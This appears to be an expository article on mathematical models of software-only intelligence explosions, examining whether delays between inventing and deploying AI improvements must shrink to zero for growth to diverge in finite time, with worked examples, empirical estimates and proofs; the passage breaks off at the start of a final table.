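# Deployment lags and finite-time growth in AI software: must the delay between invention and use vanish?

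## What is finite-time growth, and where do lags enter?

Finite-time growth is growth in which a quantity passes every finite level before some particular date. Mathematicians say the quantity diverges, or blows up, and call the date a singularity. In some models of artificial intelligence (AI) research, once AI systems carry out the research that improves AI systems, the level of software becomes infinite at a finite date, even if nobody builds another computer. These models usually simplify by assuming that an improvement speeds up research as soon as it is discovered. Real improvements must first go through tests, training runs and checks, and this delay can determine whether the modelled level of software still becomes infinite at a finite date.

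### Constant and shrinking doubling times

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that doubles every two years is about a thousand times its starting size after twenty years, and its next doubling still takes two years. It grows without limit but is finite on any given date.

Suppose instead that the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … approaches 4 but never passes it, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the quantity starts at 1, a smooth curve that fits this pattern is 4/(4 − t), where t is the time in years. It reaches 2 at year two, 4 at year three, and 8 at year three and a half. This curve is a hyperbola, and growth is called hyperbolic when the quantity follows a negative power of the time remaining.

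Doubling times can also shrink without the quantity becoming infinite in finite time. For example, the first doubling could take 2 years, the second 1 year, the third 2/3 of a year, and the nth 2/n years. These times fall towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the quantity is finite on every date. It still eventually overtakes every exponential, which is the definition of super-exponential growth. Hyperbolic growth is also super-exponential, but it does become infinite in finite time, so super-exponential growth can be of either kind. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that recent models of AI research have blurred this difference, because in the family of equations they use, all super-exponential growth becomes infinite in finite time.

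The table shows how many years each pattern needs to reach a given multiple of the starting level.

| Multiple of starting level | Every doubling takes 2 years | Doublings take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 … years | Doublings take 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 … years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 4.2 | 3.75 |
| about 1,000 | 20 | 5.9 | 4, less a day and a half |
| about 1 million | 40 | 7.2 | 4, less two minutes |
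| every finite level | never | never | 4 |

In the hyperbolic column, nearly all the growth comes at the end. Growing from a thousandfold to a millionfold takes less than a day and a half, and the next doubling takes one minute.

### Why technology might grow this way

A quantity's doubling time shrinks when its growth rate rises with its size. Human population was an early example. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) proposed in *Doomsday* that where the members of a population can communicate, more members may make the whole more productive, so that growth speeds up as numbers rise. The economist Michael Kremer later found, in work that Ord summarises, that over the last million years the growth rate of population was roughly proportional to its size. If that holds exactly, a population twice as large grows at twice the rate and needs half as long for its next doubling, so the doubling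 times follow the pattern 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4. Technology contributes to this acceleration because larger populations produce more ideas, and better technology supports larger populations.

The statistician I. J. Good made the corresponding argument about machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". The argument gives a reason to expect improvement to repeat, but it leaves open how much each round adds and how long each round takes. A series of better machines arriving one per decade would be too slow to call an explosion.

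In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published a toy model of the timing. Human engineers had been doubling computing speed at a steady pace, and Solomonoff supposed that AI systems took over their work. Each doubling would then make the AI systems work twice as fast, so they would finish the next doubling in half the time. In Ord's retelling, the first doubling takes two years and the singularity arrives at the end of year four.

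Solomonoff's loop depends on faster chips, which need factories. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, separates three loops in which AI could improve AI: through software, through chip technology and through chip production. The software loop has the shortest lags, because its slow step is training a new model, and chip production has the longest, because it requires building factories. In software-only growth, the software loop runs by itself while the stock of computers stays the same. Companies are in fact buying computers as fast as they can, but modellers hold the stock constant to find out whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion.

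Better software can increase the research labour that a fixed stock of computers supplies. If it halves the computing power that one AI researcher needs, the same machines can run twice as many. The software level, written A, stands for how much research labour a given stock of computers can supply. Software can also make each AI researcher more capable, and modellers usually convert such gains into an equivalent number of extra researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make this conversion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and describe it as potentially questionable. They estimate that one leading developer already has enough computers to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. The labour could therefore be very large from the start, and the argument is about how quickly it would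 then grow.

### From invention to use

Invention here means the moment when a researcher, human or AI, finds an improvement. Deployment is the moment when researchers first use it in further research. The deployment lag, τ (tau), is the time between the two.

Suppose that on 1 March an AI system in a laboratory finds a change to the training method that would let the same computers produce a better research model. The laboratory spends March testing the change on small models, where a failure wastes little computing time. On 1 April it starts a full training run. Such runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so the new model is ready around 1 July. After two more weeks of tests, it takes over research work from its predecessor in the middle of July. During this deployment lag of four and a half months, the discovery adds nothing to the laboratory's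 capacity to make the next one. In the middle of August the new model finds a further improvement, which has to go through the same steps before it can be used.

The loop has taken five and a half months from one discovery to the next, including the deployment lag and the month of searching. Ord calls this interval the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Unlike the doubling time, it does not take into account how large the improvement was. If one turn of the loop multiplied the software level by four, the doubling time would be half the generation time; if it multiplied the level by sixteen, the doubling time would be a quarter of it. Doubling times can therefore fall steeply even if each round takes a laboratory as long as before.

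Many improvements don't require a new training run. A change that makes an existing model cheaper to run, or a better set of tools around it, might be in use the same day. Chan and colleagues write that improved AI systems can return to research "almost immediately", but they are comparing software with the years it takes to manufacture chips and build data centres. The same paper lists long training runs among the things that could slow an explosion, though it has no direct evidence on how much they would slow it. A laboratory has a range of deployment lags at any one time. A minimum lag exists if there is some positive length of time, however short, within which no improvement can be deployed.

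A deployment lag is different from an adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's availability and its productive use by firms and people outside the laboratory. If a hospital takes eight years to reorganise its work around AI, the software loop can run many times during those years, because the laboratory does not need the hospital to train its next model. Chan and colleagues note that developers use new systems internally first, and that much of AI research could become automatic without outsiders seeing it. They also think that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology at large by very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Fast software growth is therefore compatible with slow economic change. An adoption lag slows the software loop only where the loop depends on somebody outside the laboratory, for example for feedback that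 only users can give.

The simplest growth equation has no room for any of these intervals. In it, the speed of progress at time t depends on the software level at the same t:

dA/dt = f(A(t)),

where f is some rule that turns the software level into a speed of progress. The improvement of 1 March enlarges the research workforce on 1 March. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write the delay in explicitly. In their version the workforce at time t reflects the software level a fixed time earlier, A(t − τ), while the difficulty of finding new ideas reflects the level now, A(t). The asymmetry makes sense: once somebody has found an idea, nobody can find it again, even if it has yet to do any work. Setting τ to zero gives back the simple equation.

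Leaving out a delay is often harmless. Ord gives the example of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. The sound has to cross the room before the microphone can pick it up and send it back through the loudspeaker, so the volume climbs in steps. If the two are thirty metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, and over shorter distances listeners often hear only a smooth rise. Treating the rise as smooth works because the delay is short compared with the time in which anything else changes. Hyperbolic growth breaks this condition because its doubling times eventually fall below any fixed delay. In the four-year example, the fifth doubling begins three months before the end. A three-month training run that started on that day would finish on the day of the singularity, so the infinitely many doublings in between would have to happen without the newly trained model. With a one-day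 lag, the same problem arises once software reaches about 1,500 times its starting level.

### An infinity that nobody expects

The effect of delays on a predicted infinity matters even though the infinity could not occur, because the growth equation that predicts it can still be useful. Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models expects the software level to become infinite. Chan and colleagues say that their own equations break down in the limit, because people and machines must solve some problems one after another and hardware can operate only so fast. Biologists describe a young colony of bacteria with an exponential even though the colony will run out of food, and the exponential is accurate until crowding begins to matter. A hyperbola might describe software progress equally well for a while. It would probably fail sooner than an exponential, but it climbs so fast that it could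 cover an enormous range of capability before then.

Population growth is an example of such a failure. Von Foerster and his co-authors fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of data and obtained an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Time magazine's report on the paper made clear that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen. In October 2026, a month before the date, Li and colleagues observed that the population was still finite. The curve had stopped fitting long before. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, recounts that the acceleration had depended on better technology leading to more people, and that this link broke when population growth slowed in the 1960s, some sixty years before the predicted date. A forecaster in 1960 needed to know which link would break first and how soon.

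An infinity can also be an artefact of the scale. Ord considers a system whose average time between mistakes goes to infinity on some date. This means only that its accuracy has reached 100%, which is impressive but not paradoxical. An infinite software level, however, would mean that a finite set of computers was doing an infinite amount of research labour, which is impossible. So the equation must fail before the level becomes infinite. One possible reason is a ceiling, where no better software exists for those computers and growth stops. Deployment lags are another possible reason, but they could prevent the infinity while still letting the software level rise for ever.

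Suppose that AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of computers, and that the returns to this research are high enough for the software level to diverge if every improvement took effect immediately. If each improvement instead has a deployment lag, must those lags fall to zero for the software level still to pass every finite bound before some finite date?

Whether lags must vanish for finite-time growth to occur depends partly on what "vanish" means. Ord finds that lags need not be zero from the outset, and that finite-time growth is still possible if they shrink towards zero fast enough. The answer also depends on which delay is meant. A laboratory may wait months for a new model but only hours for a cheaper way to run the old one, and the average lag need not behave like the shortest. Some people who ask about finite-time growth want to know how much could change within a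 few years, not whether growth becomes infinite. For them, a model that diverges and one that is merely super-exponential may have much the same implications.

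## Without lags, when would software progress on fixed hardware diverge?

In the lag-free model, the speed of software progress depends on the amount of research labour, and the level of software determines how much research labour it can supply. The speed of progress therefore depends only on the software level, and a little calculus shows under what conditions that level becomes infinite at a finite date.

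### From research labour to software growth

The economist Charles Jones proposed the first relationship in 1995, for technology in general. For software it reads

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β).

Here A is the software level, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, because they partly duplicate one another's work, twice as many raise the speed by only about half. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. Its effect is easiest to see in the growth rate, which is the speed of progress divided by the level:

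growth rate = δ L^λ A^(−β).

With a constant staff and a β of 0.4, every doubling of the software level lowers the growth rate by about a quarter. Growth keeps slowing but never stops. Jones suggested that a growing population had offset this slowdown by supplying more researchers.

Once AI systems do all the research, software supplies the researchers directly. If C is the stock of computers, then L = CA, so doubling the software level doubles the labour. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

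dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β),

and the growth rate becomes δ C^λ A^(λ − β). A doubling of the software level now has two effects on the growth rate. The extra labour multiplies it by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises, and each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time that the previous one took. Times that shrink by a fixed fraction have a finite sum, so the software level diverges. If λ equals β, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. The condition for divergence is therefore that r, the ratio λ/β, is greater than 1.

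The number of computers only multiplies the rate of progress by a constant. A laboratory with ten times as many would go through the same sequence of doublings faster, but the extra computers could not turn a slowing process into a divergent one.

Ord gives the same derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* but uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r have their threshold at 1, but their values almost always differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, for example, the ratio λ/β is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.05. He also notes that the equation describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence. AI systems could use some of their effort to become more intelligent instead, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

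### A worked example

Let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.4, so that λ − β is 0.2 and r is 1.5. Suppose that the software level starts at 1 and that its initial growth rate, if it stayed the same, would double the level every six months. That is a rate of ln 2 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.39 per year, so

dA/dt = 1.39 A^1.2.

Dividing by A^1.2 and integrating from time zero gives

A^(−0.2) = 1 − 0.2 × 1.39 × t.

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero when t is 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1.39), or about 3.6 years, at which point A is infinite. The solution is A = (1 − t/3.6)^(−5), with t in years.

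| Years from start | Software level with λ − β = 0.2 | Steady doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 57 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,400 | 64 |
| 3.5 | 44 million | 128 |
| about 3.6 | infinite | about 150 |

After one year the two columns are still close, and an observer with imperfect measurements might not be able to tell them apart.

In general, the time to divergence is 1 ÷ ((λ − β) × initial growth rate). It therefore depends on the difference between λ and β, while their ratio r determines only whether the level diverges. If both exponents were half as large, at 0.3 and 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but divergence would take 7.2 years. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.59, the model still diverges, but only after 72 years. A value of r slightly above 1 therefore need not produce what people would call an explosion.

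### The general test

Jones's equation assumes that progress follows a power of A. Ord asks what happens under any other rule dA/dt = f(A). At level A, climbing a small further distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to climb all the way to infinity is the sum of these small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity.

The software level diverges at t* if this integral is finite and never diverges if it is infinite. The test also requires f to be positive at every level on the way, since otherwise progress stops. For a power law, the integral is finite exactly when the exponent is greater than 1, and in the worked example it is 3.6 years.

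Ord's main example of a rule that fails the test is f(A) = A log A. The growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though very slowly, so the level stays finite at every date. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting level. A quantity that starts at 10 reaches about 500 after one unit of time, 25 million after two, and a 21-digit number after three.

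Research might follow this rule if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because each learned a little from the others' work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the rule to higher powers of A because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. But the range of such rules is narrow, because raising the logarithm to any power above 1, as in A (log A)^1.1, makes the integral finite and A diverges again. The outcome also depends on how f behaves at levels far beyond any that researchers have measured, which limits what local estimates can establish.

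### Measuring the returns to software research

Economists can estimate r from past growth. If software has improved at a steady rate, then L^λ A^(−β) must have stayed constant, which means that λ times the growth rate of research effort equalled β times the growth rate of software. So r is the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort, or the number of times software doubled while research effort doubled once.

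Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies this idea to several kinds of software. Epoch's best data are on Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change and publish the results. Epoch's researchers converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, and they measured research effort by the number of tests. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which puts the estimate only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold.

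Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, linear programming, reinforcement learning and programs that check whether logical formulas can be true. For each field, it had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and it measured effort by the number of people who published relevant papers. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, but the difference was not statistically significant in any of them. Each estimate rests on a single data point, so Epoch AI gives more weight to chess. Some of the measures also differ from A, which depends on how much research a finished system can do. The computer vision data, for instance, track how much computing it takes to train a system.

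These values are still high compared with those for other kinds of research. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, and Epoch AI got about 0.25 when it tried to reproduce the result. Software seems to lie near the threshold, while most research lies far below it. The five fields do not include language models, however, and Epoch AI concludes that the data do not provide strong evidence for a singularity from software alone.

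### Experiments need computers too

The calculation so far assumes that thought alone produces better software. In practice, researchers must also run experiments, which take computing power. Epoch AI warns that the simple model overstates the case for divergence if better software does not greatly reduce the computing power these experiments need. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, possibly because researchers needed bigger computers to find better algorithms. If so, past data on software progress include the benefits of growing hardware, which would be absent if hardware were fixed.

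How much this matters depends on how far labour can replace experiments. One common assumption is that research effort equals L^α E^(1 − α), where E is the computing power for experiments and α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1. If E stays fixed, the exponent on labour falls from λ to αλ, and the condition for divergence becomes αλ/β > 1. With α at 0.5, λ/β would have to exceed 2. Suppose a historical estimate put λ/β at 1.4 over a period when experimental computing and the number of researchers grew equally fast. Once the computing power stopped growing, αλ/β would be 0.7, which is too low for divergence.

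Even this formula lets enough labour make up for any shortage of computers. If each advance instead requires some experimental computing that labour cannot replace, extra AI researchers eventually add nothing. The speed of progress then depends on E, which is fixed, so growth slows as ideas get harder to find, whatever the value of λ/β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to measure how easily labour replaces experimental computing, using changes in the relative price of the two. The results were inconclusive.

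One reply is that growth in computing power has helped experiments less than it seems. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) argues that the most important experiments are about as large as the training runs of leading models. Those runs have grown along with computing power, so laboratories can't run more such experiments than before, and a halt in hardware growth would slow research less than the growth in total computing power suggests. Forethought also cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them down by only 40%. But the researchers were imagining a modest change from their present conditions. Automated research might multiply labour by hundreds or thousands while computing power stayed the same, and nobody has experience of such a ratio.

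A related objection is that the algorithms researchers discover may depend on having more computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that training had improved more for large models, by about 2.5 times a year, than for small ones, by about 1.5 times. Cunningham and colleagues work out an extreme case in which an improved algorithm is useless until the developer has enough computing power to exploit it, so progress on fixed hardware would stop. They also reply that developers may have found algorithms for large computers because they expected to own them. Researchers who knew their hardware would stay fixed would look for different improvements, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do.

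Extra researchers may also get in one another's way more than a constant λ allows. With constant λ, each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. A robot factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join it, because they must design, install and test changes in sequence. AI experiments similarly contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers need a million distinct plans.

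Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort can be useful at one time, and lets better technology raise it. If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of effort, the usual condition for divergence still holds. If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may speed up that growth without making it accelerate indefinitely. With this limit, r above 1 is necessary for divergence but no longer sufficient. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast the limit rises.

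### Forethought's estimate and simulations

Forethought starts from a value of 1.4, which it attributes to Epoch AI's work on computer vision, and adjusts it in steps. Its r already includes the factor α, so the threshold remains at 1.

| Consideration | Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | none | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
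| Fine-tuning, better tools and other gains after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware on which to find easy improvements | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits, up to 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

Several of these adjustments are larger than the gap between the final estimate and the threshold of 1. For example, the doubling in the second row is a judgement based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, and without it the estimate would fall well below 1. Forethought allows for this uncertainty by giving r a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it exceeds 1.

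The simulations begin when a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Forethought assumes that this makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as before, with a central value of 8. Software, measured in the equivalent number of AI researchers, previously doubled every three months, so at 8 times the speed it doubles in eleven days. In the central case λ is 0.6, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, so the exponent on A is 1.05 and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. If this continued, the software level would diverge after about eleven months.

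Software progress never becomes infinite in Forethought's simulations, because they set a ceiling on software efficiency, somewhere between a million and ten million billion times its starting level. They lower r by an equal amount at each doubling until r is zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on. The simulations therefore measure how much progress happens before growth fades.

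Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years' worth would. It attributes half of recent progress to software and half to hardware, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. Forethought trusts the broad picture more than the exact figures and singles out the distance to the ceiling as a large uncertainty. The results show that a large acceleration does not require divergence, and that an r above 1 at the start need not lead to a long explosion.

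### Are present feedback loops strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already accelerate without more people or computers. Their condition is that a 1% increase in the efficiency of algorithms raises the speed of further progress by more than 1%, meaning that the elasticity of speed with respect to efficiency is greater than 1. Better algorithms affect that speed directly, by making new ideas easier or harder to find, and indirectly, by producing more capable AI systems that contribute to research.

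Under some simplifying assumptions, the condition for divergence is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, estimated as before from two growth rates. Training algorithm efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1. The second is the response of AI capabilities to more efficient algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 6.5, measuring capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. The third is the response of research effort to AI capabilities, for which they have almost no direct evidence. The product exceeds 1 if this third number is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

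To compare this with experience, they look at the 16-point rise from Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to its Claude Opus 4.8. Early studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that it made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that present loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

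That conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The same paper lists another estimate, in which algorithms as a whole become ten times as efficient each year. Replacing only the tripling with this estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% from the survey. The threshold could also be higher, because research inputs as a whole may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would mean a lower return to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026, for example, that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

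There is also some evidence that AI systems doing research run out of easy improvements. In an experiment by the research organisation METR, an AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. It found cheap gains at first, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, much sooner than human contributors' progress did. The comparison relies on a single run by the agent.

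Passing the threshold would show only that progress accelerates at the present software level, not that it diverges. Under the rule A log A, the elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which is greater than 1 at every level above the starting point of 10 used earlier, yet the software level never becomes infinite. The acceleration can also be temporary, because elasticities can fall. Suppose a system runs two algorithms that each use half of its computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that algorithm's computing needs to zero, the system's total needs only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

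Acceleration is easier if hardware improves too. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study feedback between fields of research and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single field would grow explosively on its own.

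A two-field example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that 1% better software speeds up software progress by 0.9% and hardware progress by 0.3%, while 1% better hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.6% and software progress by 0.2%. Software's effect on itself falls short of 1 by 0.1, and hardware's by 0.4, so the product of the shortfalls is 0.04. The product of the two cross-effects, 0.3 and 0.2, is 0.06. Because this is larger than 0.04, the two fields accelerate together.

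In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues matched to AI trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. This reply to the objection about experiments relies partly on research and investment outside software, so it does not settle what would happen on a fixed stock of computers.

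### Where the models assume a zero lag

Epoch AI's version of the model assumes no lag in its equation for research effort, E(t) = cA(t), where c is the stock of computers and the same t appears on both sides. Ord first makes the same assumption with L = CA, then replaces that equation. Cunningham and colleagues draw their models as networks of arrows, with each arrow linking two quantities at the same point in time. When they present Davidson and colleagues' condition for several fields, the speed of progress in each field also depends on the current level of all the others, so a better chip design would speed up software research before anyone had manufactured the chip.

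Trammell's limit on parallel work restricts how fast researchers can find improvements, while a deployment lag delays their use. The two are easy to confuse, but a model could include either without the other.

Forethought comes closest to including a lag. Its main model makes AI labour proportional to the current software level and accounts for training time only in estimating the initial speed of progress. In the central case, the initial doubling time is eleven days, already far shorter than a full training run. Forethought therefore also simulates a variant in which developers must train new models from scratch. Each time software progress becomes twice as fast, training must take half as long, which uses up one doubling of software efficiency. If doubling the pace of progress would otherwise take five doublings of software, it now takes six. The results hardly change, and the chance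 of three years' progress in one year is still about 57%. The variant slows the acceleration but sets no lower limit on the length of a training run.

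## Why does a minimum lag rule out divergence?

In Forethought's simulations, training runs can become as short as the pace of progress requires. In a real laboratory, they would probably reach a minimum length. If every improvement takes at least some fixed amount of time to come into use, the software level cannot become infinite by any date, however large the improvements are. This can be proved by counting rounds of improvement, or by following a continuous flow of improvements through one lag after another.

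### Counting the rounds

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord treats progress as a series of rounds. If Aₙ is the software level after n rounds, and each round adds an amount f that depends on the level so far, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

The level can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many rounds finish before then or a single round adds an infinite amount. If each round takes three months, only forty fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, because a finite workforce does a finite amount of research in three months, so the level after ten years is finite.

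Rounds can differ in length, but if none is shorter than some time T, at most t/T of them can finish by time t. Ord points out that growth cannot be faster than in a loop where every round takes exactly T. A laboratory that shortened its rounds from six months to one day, and could not shorten them further, would complete fewer than 4,000 of them in ten years.

A minimum lag rules out divergence even when each round brings an enormous improvement. If each round adds the square of the current level, a level that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth round. If each round instead adds e^A, where A is the current level, the level goes from 1 to 3.7, then 45, then a 20-digit number, and after the fourth round it has more than ten billion billion digits. Both sequences are finite at every step. If the same rules applied continuously instead of in rounds,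 the first would diverge after 1 unit of time and the second after 0.37.

The doubling time does not reveal this difference. In the fifth round of the squaring example, software multiplies by about 1,800, which is nearly eleven doublings. If every round takes three months, the average doubling time is a little over eight days in the fifth round and about half that in the sixth. Ord therefore argues that only the generation time can show whether growth is heading for divergence.

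He also explains the result through compound interest. At 100% a year, £1 becomes £2 if the bank adds interest once, £2.61 if it adds interest monthly and £2.72 if it compounds continuously, so more frequent compounding adds only a little. Under the squaring rule, with time in years, 1 grows to 2 in a single yearly step, to 6.9 in twelve monthly steps and to infinity with continuous compounding. A minimum lag rules out divergence because it allows only finitely many steps in a finite time, and divergence needs infinitely many.

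### Solving one lag at a time

Laboratories do not work in neat rounds. They find improvements every day and deploy some of them every day, while others are still in testing. A more natural description makes the speed of progress depend on the software level one lag ago:

A′(t) = f(A(t − τ)).

Here A′(t) is the speed of progress at time t, which earlier equations wrote as dA/dt. During the first lag, from time 0 to time τ, the right-hand side depends only on software levels from before time 0. Those levels are finite and already fixed, so the speed of progress has a maximum during this period. The software level can rise by at most that maximum multiplied by τ, so it is still finite at time τ. The levels reached during the first lag then determine the speed during the second, and the same reasoning applies to each later lag. Any date lies within finitely many lags of the start, so the level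 is finite on every date.

Take the squaring rule with a lag of 1, and suppose that the level was 1 at all times up to 0:

A′(t) = A(t − 1)².

Between times 0 and 1, the lagged level is always 1, so progress has a constant speed of 1 and A = 1 + t. At time 1 the level is 2. Between times 1 and 2, the lagged level is 1 + (t − 1) = t, so the speed is t². Integrating gives A = 2 + (t³ − 1)/3, which reaches 4.33 at time 2. The speed in the third interval is the square of this formula evaluated one unit of time earlier, and later intervals follow in the same way.

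| Time | With a lag of 1 | Without a lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | infinite |
| 2 | 4.33 | – |
| 3 | 13.3 | – |
| 4 | 78 | – |
| 5 | about 1,600 | – |

With a much shorter lag, A would stay close to the lag-free hyperbola for longer, but it would still be finite at every date. Measuring time in lags and multiplying A by τ turns the equation with any lag τ into the equation with a lag of 1. For instance, a lag of 0.01 and a starting level of 1 give the same curve, apart from the units, as a lag of 1 and a starting level of 0.01.

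The proof also works if different improvements have different lags, as long as none is shorter than some positive minimum, because one can then solve the equation over successive intervals of that length. Without a minimum, the solution can diverge, as Ichida (2026) finds in *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* for exponentially distributed lags, which can be arbitrarily short.

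Staggering training runs lets a laboratory receive improvements more often than once per lag, but it does not shorten the lag of any improvement. Suppose the laboratory starts a run every morning and each run takes ninety days. After the first ninety days, a new model arrives every morning. But each new model contains only discoveries from at least ninety days earlier, and anything the researchers find today must wait another ninety days. The equation above already covers this case, since it has improvements entering use at every moment.

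A minimum lag limits how many improvements can build on one another in sequence. If each discovery needs the deployed result of the one before it, a chain of n deployed discoveries takes at least n lags. With a ninety-day lag, a chain can include at most four deployed discoveries within a year. Staggering can create many more chains, but the same limit applies to each.

One published theorem appears to contradict this. Jleli, Kirane and Samet (2016) claim in *Blow-up phenomena for second-order differential inequalities with shifted arguments* that, under mild conditions, a quantity must diverge if its acceleration is at least its delayed level raised to some power above 1. A counterexample is a quantity whose acceleration equals the square of its level one unit of time earlier, and whose level was 1 throughout the past. Solving one lag at a time shows that the acceleration is 1 during the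 first unit of time and finite during every later one. The proof seems to fail where it shifts a decreasing function by one lag and assumes that its value has not fallen.

### A fixed lag in the software model

In the software model, as in the version by Li and colleagues, labour depends on the deployed level, A(t − τ), and the difficulty of finding ideas on the invented level, A(t). With k for the constant δC^λ, the equation becomes

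A′(t) = k A(t − τ)^λ A(t)^(1 − β).

The present level now appears on the right as well, so the speed of progress during an interval is no longer fixed in advance. If β is less than 1, a higher present level even raises that speed immediately. To find out whether this immediate effect can cause divergence, divide both sides by A(t)^(1 − β). The left-hand side is then the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. Writing B for A^β gives

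B′(t) = βk B(t − τ)^r,

where r is λ/β as before. The speed of B depends only on its lagged level, so B can be found one lag at a time and is finite on every date. If β is positive, A is a finite power of B and must be finite too. No fixed positive lag, however short, permits divergence in this model, whatever the value of r.

For β equal to zero, the same argument works with the logarithm of A in place of A^β. The argument fails only if β is negative, which means each discovery makes the next one easier to find. The exponent on the present level is then above 1, so even a constant workforce would produce an infinite software level.

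The equation for B also gives the speed of growth. When r is above 1 and B is large, each further lag raises B to roughly the power r. Other factors affect the result, but they become negligible on a logarithmic scale. Raising a number to the power r multiplies its logarithm by r, so the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by about r in every lag. This growth is doubly exponential, which is faster than exponential but never diverges in finite time. Growth is exponential if r equals 1 and slows down if r is lower, just as in the model without a lag, so the lag leaves the threshold for acceleration at 1.

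The table adds a half-year lag to the earlier worked example, where λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the level diverges after about 3.6 years. In the lagged version, the level was 1 throughout the half-year before the start.

| Years from start | No lag | Half-year lag |
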